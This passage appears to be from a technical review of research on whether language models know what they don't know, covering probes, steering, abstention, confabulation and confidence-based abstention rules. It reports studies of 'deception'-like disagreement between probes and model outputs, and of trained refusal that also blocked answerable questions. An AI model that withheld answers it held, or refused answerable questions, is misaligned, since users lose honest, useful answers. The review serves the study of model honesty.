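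Steering also supported the account for the other two names. Activating the recognition features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that boosting features specific to Jordan on the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction.

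But this account is incomplete. Activating Haiku's unknown-name features for Jordan did not make it abstain, although the equivalent change worked in Gemma 2 2B. The interventions that succeeded had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. A model can also say "I don't know" for reasons other than missing knowledge. When a Haiku model played a young child, features for that role promoted "I don't know" in response to a question it could otherwise answer.

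### A benchmark with obscure older facts

If a benchmark contains only easy questions about facts from before a model's training cutoff and questions about later facts, a probe that only detects dates can seem to detect ignorance. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, addresses this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It includes 153 obscure questions about facts from before the cutoff that the training data probably contained. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor.

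Qwen3-1.7B sorted its own replies into three groups, using a reference answer for each question:

| Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the cutoff. On older questions, the model failed 156 times and never abstained.

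Kazei then trained probes to predict, from the hidden state just before the first word of the reply, whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer. Because such a probe might only be detecting clues in the question, such as "2025", Kazei compared each one with four classifiers without access to the hidden state. The first used the words of the question, the second used simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned, the third added the subject area, and the fourth added the difficulty category. Only a probe's margin over the best of the four is evidence that the hidden state contains information the question's text doesn't supply.

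| Model | Abstained on post-cutoff failures | Probe accuracy | Best text classifier | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 89.4% | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 83.9% | 67.6% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 2.2 |

For Qwen, the probe's margin over the text classifier rose to 9.6 points when Kazei used only post-cutoff questions. A date cue alone cannot explain why the model abstained on some of these questions and confabulated on others. Llama's margin was within the variation between test splits, but its text classifier was already close to perfect because Llama abstained on nearly all of its post-cutoff failures. On other question sets, a probe for abstention in Llama beat the text classifiers by 18.4 points (PopQA) and 25.4 points (TriviaQA).

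Predicting whether an answer would be correct was harder. On ConfabQA, probes for correctness beat the best text classifier by only 1.7 to 2.4 points across the three models. On PopQA, the margin was 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. It was only 5.8 for a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size does not explain the gap. A probe that looks accurate may therefore add almost nothing beyond what the question's wording predicts, depending on the model.

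The benchmark also has weaknesses. An automated check of its 400 post-cutoff questions flagged 22 for wrong reference answers or false premises and 43 for ambiguity. By the benchmark's own dates, 107 of the "post-cutoff" answers were already true before the stated cutoff. When a stricter grader with web search relabelled the replies, the hidden state's margin over the word-based classifier for Qwen fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points. The size of this advantage therefore depends on which replies count as abstentions.

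### Denials among the abstentions

Some replies that count as abstentions in ConfabQA are denials. Asked who starred in the 2025 film "Mickey 17", Qwen3-1.7B replied that as of its cutoff "there is no 2025 film titled *Mickey 17*". It also wrote, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury". Both were among the five abstentions to which the model assigned the highest probability per token. The first reply mentions a cutoff, but the second is false and includes no admission of ignorance.

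When asked about Ridley Scott's 2024 sequel to "Gladiator", the model gave a similar reply, denying that the film existed, but this was labelled a wrong answer. The stricter grader labelled 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong because it classified as invention what Qwen had classified as caution. The probe therefore separates replies of a certain style from other failures, rather than ignorance from denial.

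The words associated with the probe's direction support the same conclusion. Kazei passed the direction through the model's output layer to see which words scored highest. The top ten were all versions of "as", and the next was "there". Both words can begin phrases that lead to a denial, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" and "There is no such film".

### An opening that the model may not follow through

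Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B by adding a vector along this direction once, just before the first word of the reply. When the vector was about 0.9 times as long as the hidden state, 97% of 30 previously wrong replies began with one of the usual openings, but only 30% became abstentions. In the rest, the model still gave an answer. When asked who directed "Emilia Pérez", for example, it began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director.

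Forcing the reply to start with "As", without changing the hidden state, produced abstentions 37% of the time. With only 30 questions, this is too close to 30% to count as a difference. So the direction seems to control the first word, with ordinary text prediction producing the rest of the reply.

Pushing the other way removed the opening and made the model guess, but few guesses were correct, which shows that the model knew little about the facts it had abstained on. A reverse push about 0.3 times the length of the hidden state turned 53% of 30 abstentions into wrong answers and at most 7% into correct ones. All 30 replies that had been correct stayed correct. Random pushes of the same size changed at most one of the 30 abstentions.

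In Gemma 2 2B, adding vectors no larger than the hidden state itself turned 30% to 40% of wrong replies into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama had only 12 confabulations to test, too few for a clear result.

### Is answering or abstaining the default?

Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only when something triggers it, the reverse of the account for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One reason is that the model never abstained on older questions, even those it failed. If lack of knowledge were enough to make it abstain, it should have done so on some of those 156 questions. The trigger seems to be a recent date.

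The other reason comes from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. One feature was active before all 147 abstentions, but also before 49% of wrong answers. Adding its direction changed the first word to one that opens an abstention in all 30 replies tested. A similar search found no feature specific to confabulation. The strongest candidates represented topics, such as awards, or the format of an attempted answer. Kazei's explanation is that confabulation is the normal process of answering with a fact missing, so the model needs no special feature for it. But the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the hidden states, and a confabulation signal could be in the other half.

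The obscure questions are also a weak test of the Haiku account because they often ask about familiar things, such as the Academy Awards or United States presidents. If recognising a topic suppresses abstention, Haiku's circuit would also cause confabulation on these questions, as it did for Karpathy. Questions about unfamiliar names would better distinguish the two accounts.

PopQA comes closer to such a test because its questions cover facts of widely varying popularity. Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 1.7% of the questions and Llama 3.2 3B on 62.9%, although both answered only about 16% correctly. This supports Kazei's claim that Qwen answers by default. Llama also abstained on about 25 of its 57 failures on older ConfabQA questions, according to the published percentages. Kazei groups Llama with Haiku and suggests that the difference from Qwen comes from later training, since Meta trained Llama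 3 to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The experiment did not change the training of any one model, so other differences between the model families could also be responsible.

Kazei counts Gemma 2 among the models that abstain by default, citing Ferrando and colleagues. Their experiments show that name features can push Gemma towards or away from abstaining, but they don't show what Gemma does without those features. Before steering, Gemma answered many questions about unknown entities. The evidence for abstaining by default is strongest for Haiku, where researchers traced the chat format's direct effect on the "can't answer" features.

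### Impossible questions, missing evidence and false premises

A model may also recognise that a question has no answer without acting on it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, separate three reasons why a direct answer would be wrong:

- An impossible question breaks a formal rule, such as a request to divide 84 by zero.
- With missing evidence, an answer may exist, but the supplied text does not contain it.
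- A false premise is an untrue assumption that the model should correct.

The only unanswerable questions in the main experiment are impossible ones in maths and Python programming. Each is paired with a similarly worded question that has an answer, so 84 ÷ 0 might be paired with division by a nonzero number. A model that recognises the difference has grounds for denying that an answer exists, rather than just failing to find one.

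Du and Hu recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt. They removed the 100 main directions in which answerable prompts differ from one another, averaged the remaining states separately for impossible and answerable prompts, and took the difference between the averages. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this single direction separated the two groups with a mean AUROC of 0.939. The lowest score for any model and subject was 0.841. Difficulty does not explain the result, since the method separated hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61.

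The replies were much worse. Du and Hu labelled the replies of four models, with help from a language model, according to whether they acknowledged that the question had no valid answer:

| Model | Impossible maths acknowledged | Impossible code acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21 of 50 | 15 of 49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28 of 48 | 23 of 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 48 | 17 of 43 |

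Qwen3-8B's hidden states separated impossible maths problems from answerable ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.992), but when a problem was impossible, the model said so only half the time. When the models did say so, they usually wrote something like "undefined" and almost never "I cannot answer".

Du and Hu describe this as a failure to route recognition into abstention. They compared their direction with the one that models use to refuse harmful requests. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it averaged 0.087. Such a low value is not very surprising, because an impossible sum is not harmful. A more relevant comparison is with the direction separating questions that a model acknowledged were impossible from impossible questions that it answered anyway. That cosine averaged 0.40 in the six most carefully labelled cases, so recognising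 that a question was impossible was partly connected to saying so.

Steering showed that the connection can be causal. In Mistral-7B, adding the recognition direction made the model treat answerable questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model acknowledge impossible questions less often, by margins of 38 to 44 points. The other three models responded less consistently, and strong steering often made their replies nonsensical.

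The routing explanation is convincing for types of question that the hidden states separate well, but separation varies widely around the average. Du and Hu open with two failures. One model gave cot(−540°) a value of 0 (undefined trigonometry), and another treated `(1).startswith("1")` as valid code (an attribute error). In an earlier set of eight models, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometry and 0.63 to 0.89 for attribute errors, compared with at least 0.97 for division by zero in maths. On some questions in the two weaker categories, the model may not have recognised the problem at all.

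The result was different when the passage didn't contain the answer. The four models acknowledged this in only 0, 1, 2 and 4 of roughly 50 replies, too few to test whether steering could remove the acknowledgements. Steering toward abstention on questions that the passage did answer raised abstention by only 4 to 24 points more than steering in a random direction. The prompts ended with "Answer:" and didn't include permission to abstain, which probably contributed to the low rates.

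For false premises, Du and Hu tested only whether the method could detect them without being fitted to such questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across tests, so a signal that detects unanswerable questions does not reliably detect false premises. None of these results supports the idea that a single internal signal covers all the reasons not to answer.

### A familiar name does not settle a claim

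Even perfect recognition of a name would not reveal whether a particular claim about it is false. A token's hidden state draws only on that token and earlier ones, so if a claim begins with "Michael Jordan", the hidden state at "Jordan" is the same whatever comes next. The name features at that token must therefore be the same for true, false and unknown claims:

| Claim | Name | Support for and against |
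|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan played basketball | Known | ⟨1, 0⟩ |
| Michael Jordan won an Olympic medal in rowing | Known | ⟨0, 1⟩ |
| Michael Jordan owned a red bicycle when he was nine | Known | ⟨0, 0⟩ |
| Wilson Brown owned a red bicycle when he was nine | Unknown | ⟨0, 0⟩ |
| Wilson Brown is 400 years old | Unknown | ⟨0, 1⟩ |

The pairs show the support that a well-informed model should have. A model that doesn't recognize a person's name has good reason to answer "I don't know" to most claims about that person, but it can still reject the last claim because nobody lives that long.

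A name feature could correct one likely error of a truth probe. If the probe classified the claim about Wilson Brown's bicycle as false, the unfamiliar name would indicate that the model had no memorised fact to compare the claim with. This would not work for Jordan's bicycle, because his name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues' features are least informative about cases like this, where the model knows of the person but not the fact, because the features were chosen using names about which the model recalled either several facts or none.

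Separating the second claim from the third requires a signal that depends on the claim itself. Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate, a different feature in Gemma 2B that was active at the end of the question and on text about undisclosed facts. It distinguished questions the model went on to answer wrongly from those it answered correctly with an AUROC of 0.73. At the end of the question, the model has processed all of it, so the feature could reflect a missing fact about a familiar person, but it could equally reflect other causes of error.

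## Do internal warning signals track error or missing knowledge?

Researchers usually train error-detecting probes on answers labelled only as right or wrong. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the end of a request, before the model had written anything. Across 15 kinds of task, the probe's predictions of whether the response would be bad were 84% accurate on average. But the labels did not record why a response was bad. A model may lack a fact, or it may answer wrongly despite having learned the fact or a lot about the subject. If a probe detects only missing knowledge, the lack of a warning is not evidence that the response is free of other errors.

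### Ignorance and error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate wrong answers that come from ignorance from those a model gives despite having the knowledge. To test whether a model knows an answer, they ask it the same question six times. The model picks the most probable token at every step for one reply and samples tokens with some randomness for the other five. They count the model as knowing the answer if all six replies contain the reference answer, and as lacking it if none do. They exclude questions where only some of the replies contain it.

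They then change the setting and ask again the questions the model can answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for entirely factual answers. In three models from 2024, prompts of this kind led to errors on 4% to 12% of the questions the model had answered correctly all six times. Prompts that began with three wrong answers to other questions raised the error rate to 11% to 24%.

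Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected more of the errors made despite knowledge (9% to 51%) than of those made from ignorance (1% to 3%). Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because a model that has failed six times is unlikely to succeed on the seventh. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used steering instead of a prompt. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of those from ignorance.

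The 2024 study also trained a probe to classify answers as correct, wrong despite knowledge, or wrong from ignorance. The probe was right 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% of the time with the other prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. The hidden states therefore contain some information about why an answer is wrong, but too little to diagnose a single answer reliably.

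### Born in Chicago

Knowledge about a subject can itself cause an error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The correct completion is "Honolulu", but a model may write "Chicago" because Obama's name often appears near that word in training text. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If a model has no information about a woman named Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, the hallucination is unassociated.

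The experiment itself did not cover birthplaces. It used 12,293 prompts about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and tested two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers in three steps:

1. They compared each answer with Wikidata and set the correct ones aside.
2. For each prompt, they blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed.
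3. They called an error associated if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q the one after blocking, and M their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 and "Honolulu" 0.2, and blocking Obama's name changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then about 0.40. For Brenda Johnston, it should be close to 0 because her name contributed little to the answer.

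| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

A model can make an associated error whether or not it has learned the right answer. A model that writes "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace may have learned "Honolulu" and failed to retrieve it, or it may never have learned it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's paper could also have either cause. Cheang and colleagues tested how much an answer depended on the name, but not whether the model had learned the right answer.

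### Which errors the signals detect

Cheang and colleagues then tested five signals that researchers use to detect errors. Each detector learned from 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and they tested it on 200 of each. The AUROC scores for Llama 3 8B were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
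| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, but none reliably separated associated errors from correct answers. Checking whether several sampled answers agreed produced a similar gap, with 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. For example, a model that links Obama to Chicago will tend to repeat "Chicago" across samples.

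The popularity of the people asked about, measured by Wikipedia page views, affects the mix of errors in a test. For the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of all errors. If users ask mostly about well-known people, a detector tested mainly on obscure ones will therefore look better in testing than in ordinary use.

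The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse. They gave it 1,000 unassociated errors, with the answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 correct answers to keep. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, which was no higher than the 29.5% it refused among prompts it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the prompts that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

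### How much the sorting builds in

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting method partly guarantees one of their results. They found that information flows strongly from the name to the end of the prompt for both correct answers and associated errors, which is expected because they defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name. They offer two other interventions as independent checks, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name and, separately, at the last token. Both interventions changed the model's output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and less for unassociated errors.

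The first of these checks is not fully independent. The name can influence the end of the prompt only through attention, so corrupting the name and blocking attention to it interfere with the same route. Measurements that don't involve this route give better support. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the name were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same length for associated errors as for correct answers. Associated errors also resemble correct answers in page views, which come from outside the model.

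The selection could still exaggerate how hard associated errors are to detect. Cheang and colleagues chose the errors that most resemble correct answers in one internal respect, which would tend to make them similar in related respects too. The cut-off is also strict. It is an average, so some correct answers fall below it, and an "unassociated" error may depend on the name as much as those answers do.

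Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. The hidden states still contained some information about which answers were wrong, since the best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72).

### When a probe and the output disagree

Other researchers have found probes that identify the right answer when the model's output is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is Sting a police officer?" The model's output favoured "yes", while a probe on its hidden states favoured "no". The model probably made the error by associating Sting with The Police, the band he sang in.

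Some researchers had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by looking at how confident the probe and the output were when they disagreed. They distinguish three patterns:

- Confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they do not mean to imply any intention.
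- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

"Deception" was common on only one of three question sets, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On CREAK, GPT-J's output was right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. The gaps on the other two sets were 0.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, as they were less confident when the answer was uncertain. A probe can therefore outperform the output by detecting that the model has little relevant information, without any hidden access to the right answer.

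The comparison also favoured the probes, which learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its output beat the probe on two of the three sets. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the output's was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six tests, so each contained information the other lacked.

### Ranking the answers to one question

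Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore test whether a model ranks the right answers to a question above the wrong ones. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and define the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The score can come from the output, such as the probability of writing the answer, or from a probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than every output-based score. One example is Gemma 2 9B on the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model name, "B58", is also the name of a BMW engine.

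| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but it is not more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1.

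Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on about 1,700 questions with three models from 2024, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although that answer never appeared among the 1,000 samples and had a probability below 0.01. A model can therefore fail all six tries in the six-reply test of ignorance and still have information that favours the right answer.

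Using that information is harder. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the samples wherever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. On the remaining questions, the probe scored a wrong answer highest even though the right one was available.

Larger and newer models can also fail to produce facts they hold. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, report that frontier models encode nearly all the facts in the study's benchmark but often fail to recall them, and that reasoning before answering recovers many of the missed facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that a model that answers wrongly may hold the right answer but produce it only rarely.

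### A direction for correct answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, rank answers with a version of Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference method, using just 50 example questions. For each question, they subtract the average of the hidden states after the wrong answers from the hidden state after the right one, then average these differences over the questions. They score a new answer by the position of its hidden state along the resulting direction. Subtracting the wrong answers was essential. When the researchers subtracted the hidden state for an empty answer instead, the direction mostly reflected whether there was any answer, and at the selected layers, choosing answers with it was less accurate than using the model's own probabilities.

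On a set of multiple-choice science questions, choosing the answer with the highest score raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 41.0% to 61.1%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 80.4%. In judging individual question–answer pairs, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.693 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.578 for the model's probabilities. All five models were small and from 2024.

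Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the models represent whether an answer is correct but fail to use this in their output. Their results make this doubtful as a general account. The directions for science questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in most of the models, and the science direction did worse than the models' probabilities at choosing sensible endings for sentences. A general representation of correctness should transfer better across tasks. A direction learned from fifty TruthfulQA examples could instead reflect how right answers in that set differ in wording from popular misconceptions. Kazei's comparisons with text-only classifiers were meant to expose this kind of problem.

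The method also failed on answers the model had written itself. The researchers generated five answers to each trivia question and chose the one with the highest score. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer, although choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this to the format, because the direction came from short answers and the generated ones were often full sentences. A model's own errors may also be harder to recognise than wrong options supplied by others, because they fit what the model has learned, as "Chicago" fits what it has learned about Obama.

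### Which readings are compatible

Most of these findings are compatible because the studies read hidden states at different points and made different comparisons. Cheang and colleagues probed hidden states from the prompt, before the model had named an answer, and compared prompts about different people. A probe can succeed there by detecting whether the person is familiar to the model. Gekhman and colleagues probed the hidden state after an answer and compared answers to the same question. The model's familiarity with the Volvo B58 is then the same for every candidate answer, so it cannot explain why the probe ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW".

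In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to detect errors on trivia questions in a version of Mistral 7B. Its AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the tokens that state the answer. They also sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. Across four models, these probes were good at identifying questions that got many different answers (0.84 to 0.90), but not questions where the model kept repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This matches the contrast between unassociated and associated errors, although Orgad and colleagues sorted errors by repetition rather than attention.

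Before a model answers a question, its hidden states carry some model-specific information about whether it will be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of one model reading a question to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. This usually worked about as well as using the second model's own states, partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On the factual questions where they differed, a model's own states predicted its success better by about 5%, but they had no such advantage in mathematics. A probe applied before the answer may therefore mostly detect how hard the question is for models in general, and only to a small extent what this particular model can recall.

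Hidden states must carry some information about correctness, since probes can rank answers to the same question. But many disagreements between probes and outputs arise when the probe or the output is unsure, so they do not show that models generally know the right answer and withhold it.

Ranking answers correctly is not enough to distinguish a false claim from an unknown one. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the two right answers highest, but scored even the higher one only 0.465. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would classify all six answers as wrong, including "Volvo Buses".

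## Can a confidence score separate ignorance from denial?

A single cut-off at 0.5 forces a verdict on every answer, even one that scores 0.465. A system that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. In 1970, C. K. Chow showed that the best rule for a machine that reads printed characters is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading is below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more rejections.

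Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave this trade-off its modern form in 2010. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) describes the aim as making a system's answers as accurate as possible while limiting how often it abstains. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure a system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

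Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and the fifth, eighth and tenth answers are wrong. Lowering the threshold then has these effects:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
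| 0.40 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is 0.13. If the three wrong answers had the three lowest confidences, it would be 0.06, the lowest possible for a model that gets three of these ten questions wrong. The AURC therefore depends on the model's accuracy and on how well its confidence ranks its answers. It does not depend on calibration. For example, squaring every confidence would make the numbers too low, but their order would stay the same, and so would the curve.

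### When abstaining pays

The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's answer is right with probability c, answering earns on average

c − λ(1 − c).

The expected reward for answering is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, when c > λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3 and 0.9 at λ = 9. Davidov and colleagues use an equivalent scale, on which a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns r. Their rule is to abstain when the expected reward for continuing is below r, which corresponds to λ/(1 + λ).

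They apply the rule while the model is still reasoning. A small network reads the hidden states and estimates, at each token, the chance that the final answer will be right. Phi-3, a small model, got 16% of a set of olympiad maths problems right when it answered all of them. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the remaining ones right, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods tested.

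If a claim is true with probability p, the answer "false" is right with probability 1 − p. At λ = 3, a model should therefore answer "true" when p is above 0.75, answer "false" when p is below 0.25, and abstain in between. At p = 0.6, for example, "true" would lose 0.6 points on average and "false" would lose 1.4.

If λ is below 1, guessing the more probable of the two answers always has a higher expected score than abstaining. That answer has a probability of at least 0.5, and even at 0.5 the guess has an expected score of (1 − λ)/2, which is positive. With four options, the best guess has a probability of at least 0.25, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining if λ is below 1/3.

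This rule turns one number into three replies, but they do not separate ignorance from denial. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to both "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" and "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland". At λ = 3, it should call both claims false. For Johnston, as for the lottery ticket, "false" is only a guess that is likely to be right, because the model has no information about her birthplace.

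### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest score is the probability of the answer's tokens. For a longer answer, this is the product of the token probabilities, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. A model also divides its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", which name the same president. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities therefore mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning.

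Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. They sample several answers and use a textual-inference model to group those that imply each other. If group i contains a share qᵢ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a tiny Qwen model chose option D when B was right. Its token entropy was 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. D's share is 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, so the semantic entropy is 1.922 bits. Samples this varied would be extremely unlikely if the model gave D a probability close to 1, so the sampling presumably used more randomness than the original answer. Semantic entropy misses errors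 that a model repeats in every sample, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, because they score 0.

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two such scores on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the first, P(True), the prompt shows a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 for the models' own answers. Twenty examples improved the calibration, and showing the model five of its own sampled answers helped it judge short answers.

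The second score, P(IK), is the model's estimate of the probability that "I know" the answer, made before it proposes one. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia set. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". After training, the score separated questions the largest model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on completing stories and 0.62 on school maths.

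Together, the two scores could separate the claims about Obama and Johnston. These values are illustrative:

| Claim | P(True) for the stated city | P(IK) for "Where was this person born?" | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Chicago | 0.02 | 0.95 | No |
| Johnston was born in Portland | 0.02 | 0.02 | I don't know |

Kadavath and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would fail for claims such as "Wilson Brown is 400 years old", which a model can reject without knowing his age. P(IK) also measures how likely a model is to answer correctly, rather than whether it knows the answer. For example, random guessing would be right about 75% of the time on "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]?", a question Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

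These scores are fairly weak on newer reasoning models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared them on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, using four sets of questions. The average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.57 for P(True) and 0.68 for semantic entropy. Counting the tokens in the response gave 0.69, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. Among responses of similar length, token count's AUROC fell to 0.52, while semantic entropy's fell only to 0.66.

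Conformal abstention is a way to choose a threshold for any of these scores. The developer runs the model on n questions with known answers, then picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate the developer will accept. With 999 questions and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 5%, provided that the new questions come from the same distribution as the 999. The limit applies to all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers only half of them, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets the threshold on older facts and users then ask about events after the cutoff.

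### Better calibration, worse selection

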